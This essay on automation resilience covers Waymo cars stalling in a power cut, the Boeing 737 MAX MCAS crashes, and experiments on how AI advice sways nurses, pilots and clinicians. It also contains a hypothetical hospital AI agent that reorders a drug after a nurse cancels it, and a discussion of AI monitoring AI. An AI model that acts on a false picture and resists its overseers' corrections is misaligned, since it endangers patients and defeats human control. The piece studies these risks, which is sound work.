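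Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm, but reports to the city peaked between six and eight, probably because cars already stuck still had to get out. This resembles the ward that calls for help at one o'clock. The outside help came mostly from public employees with little capacity to spare, as the fire department was handling 58% more calls than on an average day. The city documented at least four incidents in which first responders moved a car, while Waymo knew of two. Waymo's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved most of the other cars that couldn't drive away, and the company counted 62 manual retrievals in all.

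Waymo has since made its cars more robust to power cuts. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars no longer need to contact remote staff at traffic lights that have lost power, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Other events have still disrupted the cars. ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. In November, Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) described traffic jams around several cars that couldn't get through flooded streets.

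Waymo seems to have acted sooner in the November storm than it had in the blackout. The company said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before pausing service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record, an incident registry (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Woods would recommend acting early in this way, although a forecast storm gives more warning than a substation fire.

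The cars can still be safe on an ordinary day. Waymo says they have 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. Woods (2022) notes in *Resilience is a Verb* that a system can be both reliable and brittle, and these cars may be an example. A city could reasonably accept an occasional traffic jam in return for fewer serious crashes, but San Francisco worries that the next jam will come during an earthquake, with a much larger fleet on the roads. Waymo is already expanding to 15 US cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

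### Would a more general AI escape the argument?

Waymo's software does one job, whereas a general-purpose model has a much wider competence envelope. It can read an emergency bulletin, interpret a photograph of a flooded street and follow a firefighter's instructions in ordinary language, even if nobody programmed it for those cases. By late 2026, such models had also proved mathematical conjectures that people had failed to prove for decades, so they do more than repeat familiar examples. They can handle many events that would have stopped older automation.

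Woods's argument still applies in principle, because a general model has finite computing power, information and authority to act. But the boundary of what the model can handle may hardly matter in practice if it is far enough away. It is more useful to know whether people or the model itself can detect where that boundary is.

Woods argues that AI developers overestimate what their algorithms can do and underestimate how hard real-world surprises are. He also expects people to give more capable machines more authority, so the remaining failures will have larger consequences. These claims are general and don't establish which events a particular model can handle.

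To find the limit of what the model can do reliably, someone would have to test it on slightly changed versions of tasks it has already done correctly. If it sometimes fails on an easy variant, one success is weak evidence that it will handle the next case. People can work around a limit if they know where it is, but they will find it harder to keep help ready for failures on tasks that look easy.

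A model could compensate for an unclear boundary by recognising when it doesn't know something and asking for help instead of guessing.

But a model that guesses less often will refer more questions to staff, who must be free to answer them. Suppose the copies of a model running across a hospital group receive 2,000 questions in one hour that they can't answer. If they guess wrongly at half and refer the rest, they produce 1,000 wrong answers and 1,000 requests for help. If they guess wrongly at only one in 20, they produce 100 wrong answers but 1,900 requests. The more cautious model is safer as long as staff can keep up. If they can't, requests will back up, as they did at Waymo.

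Ordinarily, 2,000 such questions might be spread over a month. But copies of one model share the same weak points, so an unusual event could produce all the questions at once, just as the blackout left many Waymo cars requesting help from the same remote staff. Human experts would probably struggle with different things at different times. General-purpose models therefore make the argument less pressing for everyday surprises, but not for events that affect every copy together. They also don't remove the separate danger that a model acts on a false picture of the situation and so never raises a question.

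### Is the theory too vague to refute?

A sceptic could say that none of this tests Woods's theory. Every system has limits, and a fleet of thousands of cars will sometimes get stuck whether or not he is right. His terms also fit any outcome, because any collapse can be explained by exhausted capacity to adapt and any survival by graceful extensibility.

Woods weakens his case in *Resilience is a Verb* when he dismisses three reasons that organisations give for not investing in the ability to handle surprises. The reasons are that surprises are rare, that the record is improving, and that poor responses come from people who didn't follow the rules. He calls these mistaken rationalisations, but surprises are rarer in some systems than in others, and some records are improving. Whether the investment is worthwhile depends on figures that someone has to collect for each system.

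Still, the theory implies several things that could turn out to be false:

- If two systems have equally good records, the one with less capacity in reserve will do worse in a surprise.
- Units that call for help while their reserve is shrinking will do better than units that wait for an overload, even after counting the cost of false alarms.
- Units that can lend each other capacity will cope for longer than units with the same total resources that can't.
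- People will usually overestimate how far their own systems can stretch.

To test any of these, researchers would have to measure the reserve before the event, because otherwise they could just infer it from the result. Little of the theory would remain except its assumptions if the measured reserve predicted performance in emergencies no better than the past record did, or if systems with almost no slack coped with surprises as well as systems with plenty.

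The San Francisco case can't settle this, because nobody published a measurement of Waymo's reserve before the blackout. An earlier incident suggests the reserve may have been small. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the same hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. If a few calls could overload the hotline in June, a city-wide outage was likely to do so too.

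Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues (2025) make similar criticisms in *Resilience Engineering - Theoretical and Practical Reflections on a 20-Year Journey*. They find that most work in the field consists of particular case studies. They note that resilience engineers urge organisations to look ahead, but mostly study events that have already happened. They also think the field relies too heavily on a few prominent researchers, including Woods and Hollnagel, and has produced little self-criticism. They want firmer evidence that the measures the field recommends to managers improve front-line work. Hollnagel himself says that his four potentials rest on practical reasoning rather than data.

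The reviewers are more hopeful about Woods's theory, and report that methods based on it are starting to show results in software engineering and railways. Their review is not systematic. They also work in the field, which makes their criticism more credible but is also a reason to be careful with their optimism.

Researchers disagree about the word "resilience". Mentges, Halekotte and colleagues (2023), in *A resilience glossary shaped by context*, cite a review that compared 251 definitions of it, as well as critics who call it a buzzword. They don't accept Woods's view that brittleness is the opposite of resilience, and think it has no true opposite. They do describe a way to compare systems, which is to plot how far each one's performance falls during a disruption and how quickly it recovers.

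Such a curve can be drawn only after the event, whereas capacity for manoeuvre is supposed to give a warning beforehand. A good test would record a system's reserve on an ordinary day, stage a surge in demand, and check whether the reserve predicted the curve. San Francisco has asked the state to require something close to the staged surge. Robotaxi companies would rehearse their emergency plans with the city, first on paper and then, if the city asks, on the road.

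## What happens when powerful automation acts on a false picture of the situation?

During the San Francisco blackout, many of Waymo's cars stopped and sent requests for help. This blocked the streets, but it also showed people that the cars had reached a limit. A machine with a false picture of its surroundings gives no such warning, because nothing in its data looks wrong. It keeps acting, and if it is powerful enough, the people supervising it may have to struggle to override it.

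In 1950, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned about literal-minded machines. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) describes such a machine as one that can't tell whether its model matches the world. A thermostat next to a hot lamp is a harmless example. It measures 25 degrees and turns off the heating. That would be right if the whole room were that warm, but the far end is cooler, and people there get cold.

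In 2024 the safety researcher Sidney Dekker and Woods applied Wiener's warning to machines much more powerful than a thermostat. They worry about machines that are wrong, strong, silent and hard to direct.

Automation is wrong, in their sense, when its action fits its model of the situation but not the situation, which can happen even when the software does exactly what its designers specified. Automation is strong when it has the authority to act on its own and enough power to override the people supervising it. On an airliner, the designers grant some of this authority, and the pilots may have no say in it.

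"Silent" means that the machine gives people little idea of what it is doing, even if the cockpit is full of alarms. The opposite is observability, which is how easily people can see what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. A pilot would also want to know how the automation got into its current mode.

Directability is how easily people can change what a machine is doing while it is doing it. A pilot would ask how to make the machine do something else and how to make it stop. An off switch may only let the pilot stop it.

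An automation surprise occurs when the automation does something other than what the crew expects. Researchers have studied these surprises since highly automated cockpits spread in the 1980s. Some are hard even for professionals to understand, and a crew in the air has to find the explanation while also flying the aircraft. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe asked 202 airline pilots to explain five cases of unexpected behaviour. The share who gave a complete and correct answer ranged from 19% to 86% across the cases.

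### One sensor and Lion Air Flight 610

The best-known example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose pointed too high.

The MCAS software relied on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail when the angle was high, the flaps were up and the pilots were flying by hand.

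The aircraft had a sensor on each side of its nose to measure the angle, but MCAS used only one of them. If that sensor read too high, MCAS pushed the nose down on an aircraft that was flying normally. Pilots could push it back up with electric trim switches on the control wheel, which moved the same stabiliser. About five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS could push the nose down again, and it would keep doing so for as long as the sensor read too high.

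On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The new one was off by 21 degrees, and the installation test didn't reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS, but the crew used two cut-out switches to turn off the stabiliser's electric motor and landed safely.

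Their report to the mechanics did not mention the cut-out switches or the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives lists this omission among the factors that contributed to the accident the next morning.

Flight 610 left Jakarta with the same faulty sensor and 189 people on board. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns pilots of a stall. The two pilots' displays showed different airspeeds and altitudes. The captain called for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer needed more than a minute to find it and start reading. The checklist was a reasonable choice, but it dealt with a different effect of the faulty sensor.

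Meanwhile, MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes, and each time the crew trimmed the nose back up. The captain then asked the first officer to take over, apparently without explaining what he had been doing with the trim. MCAS pushed the nose down for another eight seconds, and the first officer responded with one second of trim. The aircraft hit the sea a minute after he took control, killing everyone on board.

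Dekker and Woods write that MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than pilots could counter with their switches. The flight data partly support this. In eight seconds, MCAS moved the stabiliser about two units on its scale, while the captain's switches moved it about 1.6. But the captain made up the difference by holding the switches longer, and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. MCAS was powerful mainly because it never stopped, so the crew had to keep countering it without knowing what it was.

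### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told airlines about MCAS. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that regulators ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movements but did not require formal training.

On 10 March 2019, Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. EAIB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022), the official Ethiopian report, reports that the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees soon after lift-off, while the right sensor's stayed near 15. The false reading set off the stall warning and corrupted the captain's airspeed and altitude readings. It made the autopilot lower the nose to reach a minimum speed that a computer had miscalculated. It also led another computer to stop sending valid commands to the automatic throttle, without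 an explicit alert.

Then the autopilot disconnected, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS activated. The table shows the stabiliser's position on a scale from 0, fully nose-down, to 17, fully nose-up. It was at 5.6 for take-off.

| Time | Event | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 5:40:00 | MCAS pushes the nose down for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 5:40:14 | The captain trims up for two seconds | 2.3 |
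| 5:40:22 | MCAS pushes down again, and the captain trims up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| 5:40:38 | The crew turn off the electric trim | 2.3 |
| 5:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabiliser doesn't move | 2.3 |
| 5:41:47 | The first officer offers to trim by hand, and soon reports that it isn't working | 2.3 |
| 5:43:11 | With the electric trim back on, the crew trim up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
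| 5:43:21 | MCAS pushes down for about five seconds | 1.0 |

The crew turned off the electric trim, as Boeing had recommended, 38 seconds after the first push. This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser where MCAS had helped to put it. The pilots then had to keep the nose up by pulling on their control columns with an average force of 94 pounds. They could still move the stabiliser by turning a wheel in the cockpit, but at high speed the air pressed so hard on the tail that this could take more strength than they had.

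After two and a half minutes, the pilots apparently turned the electric trim back on. They needed its motor, but the switches could not restore it without also restoring MCAS. MCAS then pushed the nose down a fourth time, which put the aircraft into a dive, and all 157 people on board died.

Dekker and Woods attribute the failure of manual trim to the speed of the dive MCAS commanded, but EAIB's timeline doesn't quite fit this explanation. The first officer tried the trim wheel at about 340 knots, more than a minute before the final dive, when the aircraft was about 3,000 feet above the airport. The aircraft was already flying fast without being in a dive because the engines had stayed near take-off power.

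This detail matters to the argument over the crew's responsibility, because they could have reduced power. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, says operators had received the information about MCAS four months before the crash. Aviation Week reports that the NTSB also concluded the crew could have recovered by following the procedures they had.

The second crew was better informed than the first, as the NTSB says, but the pilots had to apply this information with the column shaking, two sets of readings disagreeing and the ground close below. They also had little opportunity to practise. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) notes that MAX simulators existed but did not simulate MCAS.

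One of the three crews who faced the problem on these flights landed safely. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would cope, but they show that recovery was possible and that Boeing could not rely on it. According to Creedy, Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds. On Flight 302, the captain was soon pulling hard on the column, but he did not use the trim switches until 14 seconds after the push began.

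The NTSB and the Ethiopian investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. The NTSB thinks something hit it, most likely a bird, while the Ethiopian investigators emphasise earlier electrical faults. On either account, MCAS acted on an angle reading that was far from the true angle.

### Eighteen incidents and accidents

Two crashes of one aircraft type can't establish a general pattern. Woods summarises a 2025 re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. For each event, they traced what the automated systems did and how mismatches between the machines, the crew's understanding and the actual situation developed and were resolved, a method they call automation-centred process tracing.

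They reached six main findings:

1. Automated systems can interfere with the crew and with each other. They can overrule the crew's attempts to fix a problem, hide another system's fault, or compensate for it until the aircraft is in a state that is even harder to recover from.
2. Safeguards against automation failures can themselves fail. A missed fault delays the diagnosis, and a false alert can prompt the wrong action.
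3. Connections between systems can spread a local failure. They can also make a backup depend on the same part as the system it is meant to replace.
4. More complex automation can make faults harder to diagnose. The available signs may be ambiguous, and too many alerts can bury the important one.
5. Crews can struggle to keep the automation's settings in step with events. They may not know which system controls what, and they may get control back late and abruptly.
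6. Crews have limited time to respond. A misbehaving system can speed events up, or fail during a busy phase of flight when there is little time to think.

Flight 302 illustrates most of these findings. One sensor disturbed the autopilot, the throttle and MCAS, and the crew had only a few minutes to distinguish their effects. The third finding is especially useful to designers, because an engineer who examines each system separately can miss something they all depend on.

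The findings show what can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does. Woods's summary doesn't explain how Rayo and colleagues chose the 18 cases. If they looked for events in which automation had misbehaved, they would have found misbehaviour even if it were rare. Like other accident data, the sample also leaves out flights in which automation prevented an accident.

All six findings of the re-analysis are about hindrance, although its title refers to cases in which automation "helped and hindered". The summary comes closest to describing help when it says that crews played a central part in resolving problems by reconfiguring the automation, which could mean turning off a faulty system and relying on others that still worked. The regulator expects both effects to continue. FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) says that new automation could reduce risk further,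 but that highly complex systems and changes to pilots' tasks bring new risks.

### Was it just a bad design?

Many engineers would say that the MAX accidents resulted from ordinary design faults with standard remedies, and that no general theory is needed to explain them. MCAS relied on one sensor when the aircraft had two, and it could activate repeatedly.

Boeing changed MCAS in three main ways. The system now activates only if both sensors agree, it activates only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always override it with the control column. The company says these changes will prevent the conditions of the Lion Air accident from ever happening again.

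*Candidate Software Process Flaws for the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm* (2020) also looks for the cause in engineering. It treats automation as a stand-in for human intent, which suggests that the software engineers either intended the wrong thing or implemented their intent badly. The grounding of the MAX also prompted reviews of the certification process to find gaps in regulatory oversight, as Elias (2019) describes in *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification*.

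Strong evidence supports this reading. The simulator tests during development did not cover the Lion Air scenario, in which MCAS activated repeatedly while other warnings competed for attention. Dekker and Woods go further and say that MCAS was not part of the aircraft's safety case, the argument that it was safe to fly. That seems too strong, because the Ethiopian report discusses a formal assessment of the hazards from MCAS failures. However, that assessment relied on pilots responding quickly to a simpler failure than the one they faced.

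A MAX with the new software would very probably have survived both faults. Dekker and Woods accept that standard methods could have fixed MCAS, but reply that the next case will involve a different machine and a different bad input. They point to similar failures in drug pumps, radiation treatment and financial trading, and complain that engineers treat each one as a separate mistake.

Redundancy also protects less well than it appears to. Suppose a sensor reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000. If two such sensors fail independently, both will read falsely high on the same flight once in 10 billion flights. But if one fault in 100 affects both sensors, perhaps because the same mechanic set them up wrongly, a double failure will occur about once in 10 million flights. The second sensor still makes the danger 100 times rarer, but assuming independence would understate the remaining risk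 by a factor of 1,000.

Automation can act on a false picture even when it has three sensors to compare. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 was on a test flight near Perpignan, France. French investigators found that water had frozen inside two of its angle-of-attack sensors, which stuck at nearly the same value. The flight computers then rejected the third sensor, which was working. When the crew slowed down to test the stall protection, it didn't activate, and all seven people on board died.

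An extra warning might not have helped the MAX crews much either. Boeing had intended the aircraft to show an alert when the two sensors disagreed, but the alert didn't work on about 80% of the fleet. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* argues that such an alert is no use to pilots who don't know that the disagreement can affect MCAS. The alert would have shown them that the sensors disagreed, but not that MCAS was pushing the nose down.

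Dekker and Woods also object to how people define "the automation". The MCAS software did what its designers had specified, so a definition limited to software places the failure in the sensor. The automation did fail if the definition also covers the sensor, the alerts and the means of taking over. This wider definition is more useful because passengers depend on all of those parts working together.

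They want engineers to treat strong, silent misbehaviour as a top-level failure in every risk analysis and test programme for highly autonomous systems. They think the cost is justified because such accidents are so expensive, but they support this with examples of large losses and don't compare the costs with the expected savings. The extra work might not be worth it for a system with little authority.

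The two readings are less opposed than they sound. *HIFuzz* (2023) describes a way to test small drones by varying what their human operators do, including things the designers didn't expect. The tests uncovered an unanticipated struggle for control between operator and drone that closely resembled the one on the MAX. So good engineering can find this kind of failure in advance if the tests include the people. A test of the drone's software alone would probably have missed it.

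### From MCAS to AI agents

Neither MCAS nor the other systems in these two accidents learned from data, so the accidents are evidence about AI only where an AI system shares the features that made MCAS dangerous. An AI agent with authority to act can have most of those features.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent that can order drugs, and the laboratory mixes up two blood samples. A patient's chart now shows dangerously low potassium when the level is normal, so the agent orders potassium. A nurse doubts the result and cancels the order but doesn't correct the chart. An hour later the agent reviews the chart, finds low potassium and no treatment, and orders the drug again. Both orders would be appropriate if the chart were correct. If the nurse has gone home by then, her replacement may not know why she cancelled the first order and could give a dose that harms the patient.

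This agent has the same weaknesses as MCAS. It acts repeatedly on one bad input, and cancelling an order doesn't correct the false picture behind it. Turning the agent off would stop new orders but leave the old ones in place, just as the cut-out switches left the stabiliser nose-down. If the ward also relied on the agent to order other patients' drugs, the staff might soon turn it back on.

The comparison with MCAS is imperfect. MCAS applied a fixed rule to one number, so it had no way to check a reading of 74.5 degrees. A capable AI agent could notice that the two sensors disagreed, or that the patient's potassium had been normal that morning, and request another test. It also interprets instructions much less literally than the machines that worried Wiener in 1950. The hospital might have hours to catch the mistake, whereas the crew of Flight 302 had minutes.

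The agent's flexibility also makes its next action harder to predict. Once engineers knew the rule that MCAS followed, they could work out when it would activate, but an agent may respond differently to two charts that look almost the same. People can ask the agent for its reasons, but those will rest on the same false picture.

The agent can also get its false picture from more sources, such as an old note, a misread scan or a message from another agent. A hospital might add a second AI to check the first, but Woods warns that people then have to monitor automation that is monitoring other automation. The second AI also needs its own information. If both systems read the same chart, both could wrongly recommend potassium, and it would take another blood sample to reveal the error.

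Woods thinks developers are "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice". Whether he is right depends partly on how well AI agents check their information, which we can't learn from aircraft accidents.

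## How does AI advice change people's decisions when it is right and when it is wrong?

The hospital agent in the potassium example could order the drug itself. When an AI only advises, its errors cause harm only if someone accepts the advice, so hospitals rely on nurses and doctors to catch them. Researchers can test how well this works by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong and comparing their decisions with those of people who had no advice.

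### The nurse experiment

In an experiment published in June 2025, Morey, Rayo and Woods had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each review ten past intensive care cases, as if monitoring the patients remotely. Most of the students were undergraduates, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). For each case, participants saw the patient's details, vital signs and lab results on a display, then rated their concern for the patient from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to emergency patients and low ratings to the others.

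The experiment compared four conditions:

- no help from AI
- a prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- annotations that highlighted the data most relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

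These percentages express the change in participants' concern as a share of the gap between their concern for emergency patients and for other patients without AI. They don't count errors or harmed patients. Suppose that, without AI, participants rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for other patients, a gap of three points. If a misleading prediction makes them 100% worse, their concern about an emergency patient falls by three points to 4, the same as their usual concern about other patients. At 120% worse, it falls to 3.4. At 67% better, it rises to 9.

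The percentages also describe only the effects of very good and very bad predictions. Many predictions fall somewhere in between, and so do their effects.

Two of the results surprised the researchers. One was that participants and the algorithm did not make up for each other's weaknesses. Participants working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, so together they could in principle have done well on both these cases and the ones that suited the algorithm. But when one of these easy cases came with a misleading prediction, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse. They didn't reliably recognise which predictions to ignore, which is the filtering problem that Woods raised in 1985.

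The other surprise was that adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Rayo told Ohio State University that it "swept everything else away". Annotations shown without the prediction had a similar but weaker effect, helping when they were good and misleading when they were bad.

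### Bias, choice or a change in thinking?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong, despite available evidence to the contrary. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, explains that researchers first described this bias in aviation. The nurse experiment fits the definition because the patient's vital signs were on the same display as the misleading prediction. But the term doesn't explain why people behave this way.

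The students may have followed the algorithm on purpose. A student who believes that it is usually better than she is could sensibly follow it every time. She would then do better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, which is the pattern the researchers found.

Morey, Rayo and Woods reject this explanation. They conclude from further analyses that participants were neither making too little effort nor consciously handing the decision to the AI. They think the advice changed how participants thought about the patient. They don't explain in their AI Frontiers article how they ruled out deliberate reliance, but their view has some support, because bad annotations also misled the group that saw only annotations and had no verdict to defer to. Highlighting some of the data may have drawn their attention away from the rest. This evidence isn't decisive, because participants could also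 have taken a lot of highlighting as a hint that the algorithm had assessed the patient as being in danger.

The right remedy depends on why nurses follow wrong advice. If they choose to defer to the model, the hospital can tell them where it is weak, and they can choose differently. If the advice changes what they notice, a warning may not help much, because they won't know they have missed anything. The hospital would then have to change when the advice appears or what it contains.

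### Pilots and the eastern route

Older experiments on flight planning reveal more about people's reasoning because the researchers asked pilots to think aloud. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four problems in which bad weather lay on the planned route. Their software searched for efficient routes and did not learn from data. Ten pilots sketched their own routes while the computer calculated the fuel and time. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that met limits on turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools and also saw a route suggested by the computer as soon as each problem began.

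The third problem was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested an eastern route that passed between two severe thunderstorms. One of the ten sketching pilots chose this route, compared with three of those who could ask for suggestions and four of those who got one automatically. Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in an earlier account, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, that one design caused "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan. With ten pilots in each group, a difference between one and four could easily be due to chance.

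Nine of the ten pilots who got an automatic suggestion also worked out a detailed route in a different direction, while only five of the sketching pilots did. Several of the nine drew a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route. They don't seem to have considered what would happen if the storms on either side of the computer's route moved. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

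Layton and colleagues therefore call "overreliant" a shallow label. These pilots weighed alternatives but rejected a good one because of a single flaw, then accepted the computer's route by default.

In the first problem, for example, 18 of the 20 pilots who could get routes from the computer chose one that passed fairly close to a storm, compared with 2 of the 10 who sketched their own. Both routes were reasonable that time, but only sketching made pilots think about the uncertainty in the forecast. They had to choose each leg of the route, so they zoomed in on the map, saw how near the next leg came to the storm and began to wonder whether the forecast was right. Most of the others looked at the whole route on a national map and thought it looked fine.

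The computer also helped in the second problem. Four of the sketching pilots chose a southern route into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, while all ten pilots with automatic suggestions went north.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, report on the 30 pilots and on 27 airline dispatchers. They conclude that an early suggestion influences how people assess the situation and evaluate other solutions. Morey, Rayo and Woods believe something similar happened to the nurses. The two sets of findings aren't fully independent, since both come from the Cognitive Systems Engineering Laboratory at Ohio State.

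### Radiologists, ear doctors and dermatologists

Other teams have found effects ranging from severe harm to large gains. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the most dramatic result, from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

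These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so part of the drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, and the figures overstate the harm of wrong advice relative to no advice. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more often than a hospital would be likely to accept.

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* reports nearly the opposite. Clinicians diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's answer. Across 1,300 assessments, they then corrected 384 of their initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. The AI had disagreed with the initial diagnosis in only 13 of those 46 cases, so wrong advice can explain at most 13 of the new errors.

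In the same study, rejecting the AI's advice seems to have caused more wrong diagnoses than accepting it. Clinicians at first disagreed with the AI in 499 cases. They accepted its answer in 395 of these, and 16 of their final diagnoses were wrong. They rejected it in the other 104, and 71 were wrong. The AI was probably also wrong in some of those 71 cases, but training doctors to be more sceptical of this tool would probably make their diagnoses less accurate.

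Some wrong decisions made with AI advice would have happened without it, because cases that mislead a model can also mislead people. *AISIM*, a study of an AI tool for radiologists and general practitioners, allowed for this by comparing diagnoses made with and without the tool on cases the AI got wrong. When the tool's top three suggestions were all wrong, the odds that a user's diagnosis would match one of them were about 3.8 times higher with the tool than without it.

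Advice can also have little effect in either direction. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists classified 24 cases on their own and could change each answer after seeing the AI's. Their accuracy rose by 3% when the advice was correct and fell by 7% when it was incorrect. Committing to an answer first may have protected them, as drawing their own routes seems to have protected some of the pilots. But the clinicians in the ear study also answered first and often changed their minds, so answering first can't be the whole explanation. How much the AI's advice added to what the clinicians already knew probably matters as well.

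### Is the pair better than either alone?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) statistically combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone, by a fairly large 0.64, but worse, by 0.23, than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

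The average conceals a large difference between tasks. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI, by 0.54. One team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks, illustrate both outcomes:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
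| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This may be true of a task overall, but the nurse experiment suggests that it isn't true of every case, because misleading predictions led participants to misjudge patients they would have judged correctly on their own.

On average, then, the pairs did better than people alone, but they did not meet Woods's harder standard of doing better than either the person or the AI alone. A hospital that requires a nurse to make the decision may only need the pair to do better than the nurse alone. Neither comparison separates cases when the advice was right from cases when it was wrong, so AI advice can cause serious harm in a few cases even when the average gain is large.

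Another group re-analysed the 74 papers from which these experiments came. Their paper, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), argues that the discouraging result arose partly because the experiments neglected human learning. People new to a system can hardly know where it fails. The paper also notes that human and AI judgements combine well when they are made independently and merged by a formula. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports the same for medicine, from more than 40,000 diagnoses. So the complementary strengths that Morey, Rayo and Woods hoped for do exist, but they may be lost when people see the machine's answer before forming their own.

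### Do explanations help?

Designers often add explanations so that people can judge the advice. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis, reports that, on average, people do better with explained advice than with no support, but little better than with unexplained advice. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference between systems with and without explanations.

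An explanation can do harm if it makes a wrong answer more convincing. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations significantly reduced the students' diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Novices may be especially vulnerable because they know too little to notice that a plausible explanation is wrong.

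The most encouraging result comes from a fact-checking experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), which tested several kinds of AI help, including the model's verdict and the evidence it had found. The paper reports results for claims on which the model had low confidence. Help that included the verdict raised accuracy most when the verdict was correct and lowered it most when the verdict was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't rise. Showing people only the evidence and search results raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims that the model judged correctly. On claims that it got wrong, they scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, which was not a significant difference.

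The evidence may have worked better than the nurses' annotations because the search results let people check a claim against outside sources, while the annotations highlighted numbers that were already on the display. But without the AI's verdict, people lose some of the benefit when the AI is right. For a model that is nearly always right, that loss could be larger than the harm avoided when it is wrong.

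In another experiment, AI help improved accuracy without measurable harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 difficult questions on which the AI had low confidence. A form of help called "Top-2" raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the 46 questions that the AI answered correctly. On the 76 that it got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of overreliance. That seems harsh, because a tool with these effects would be useful in a hospital.

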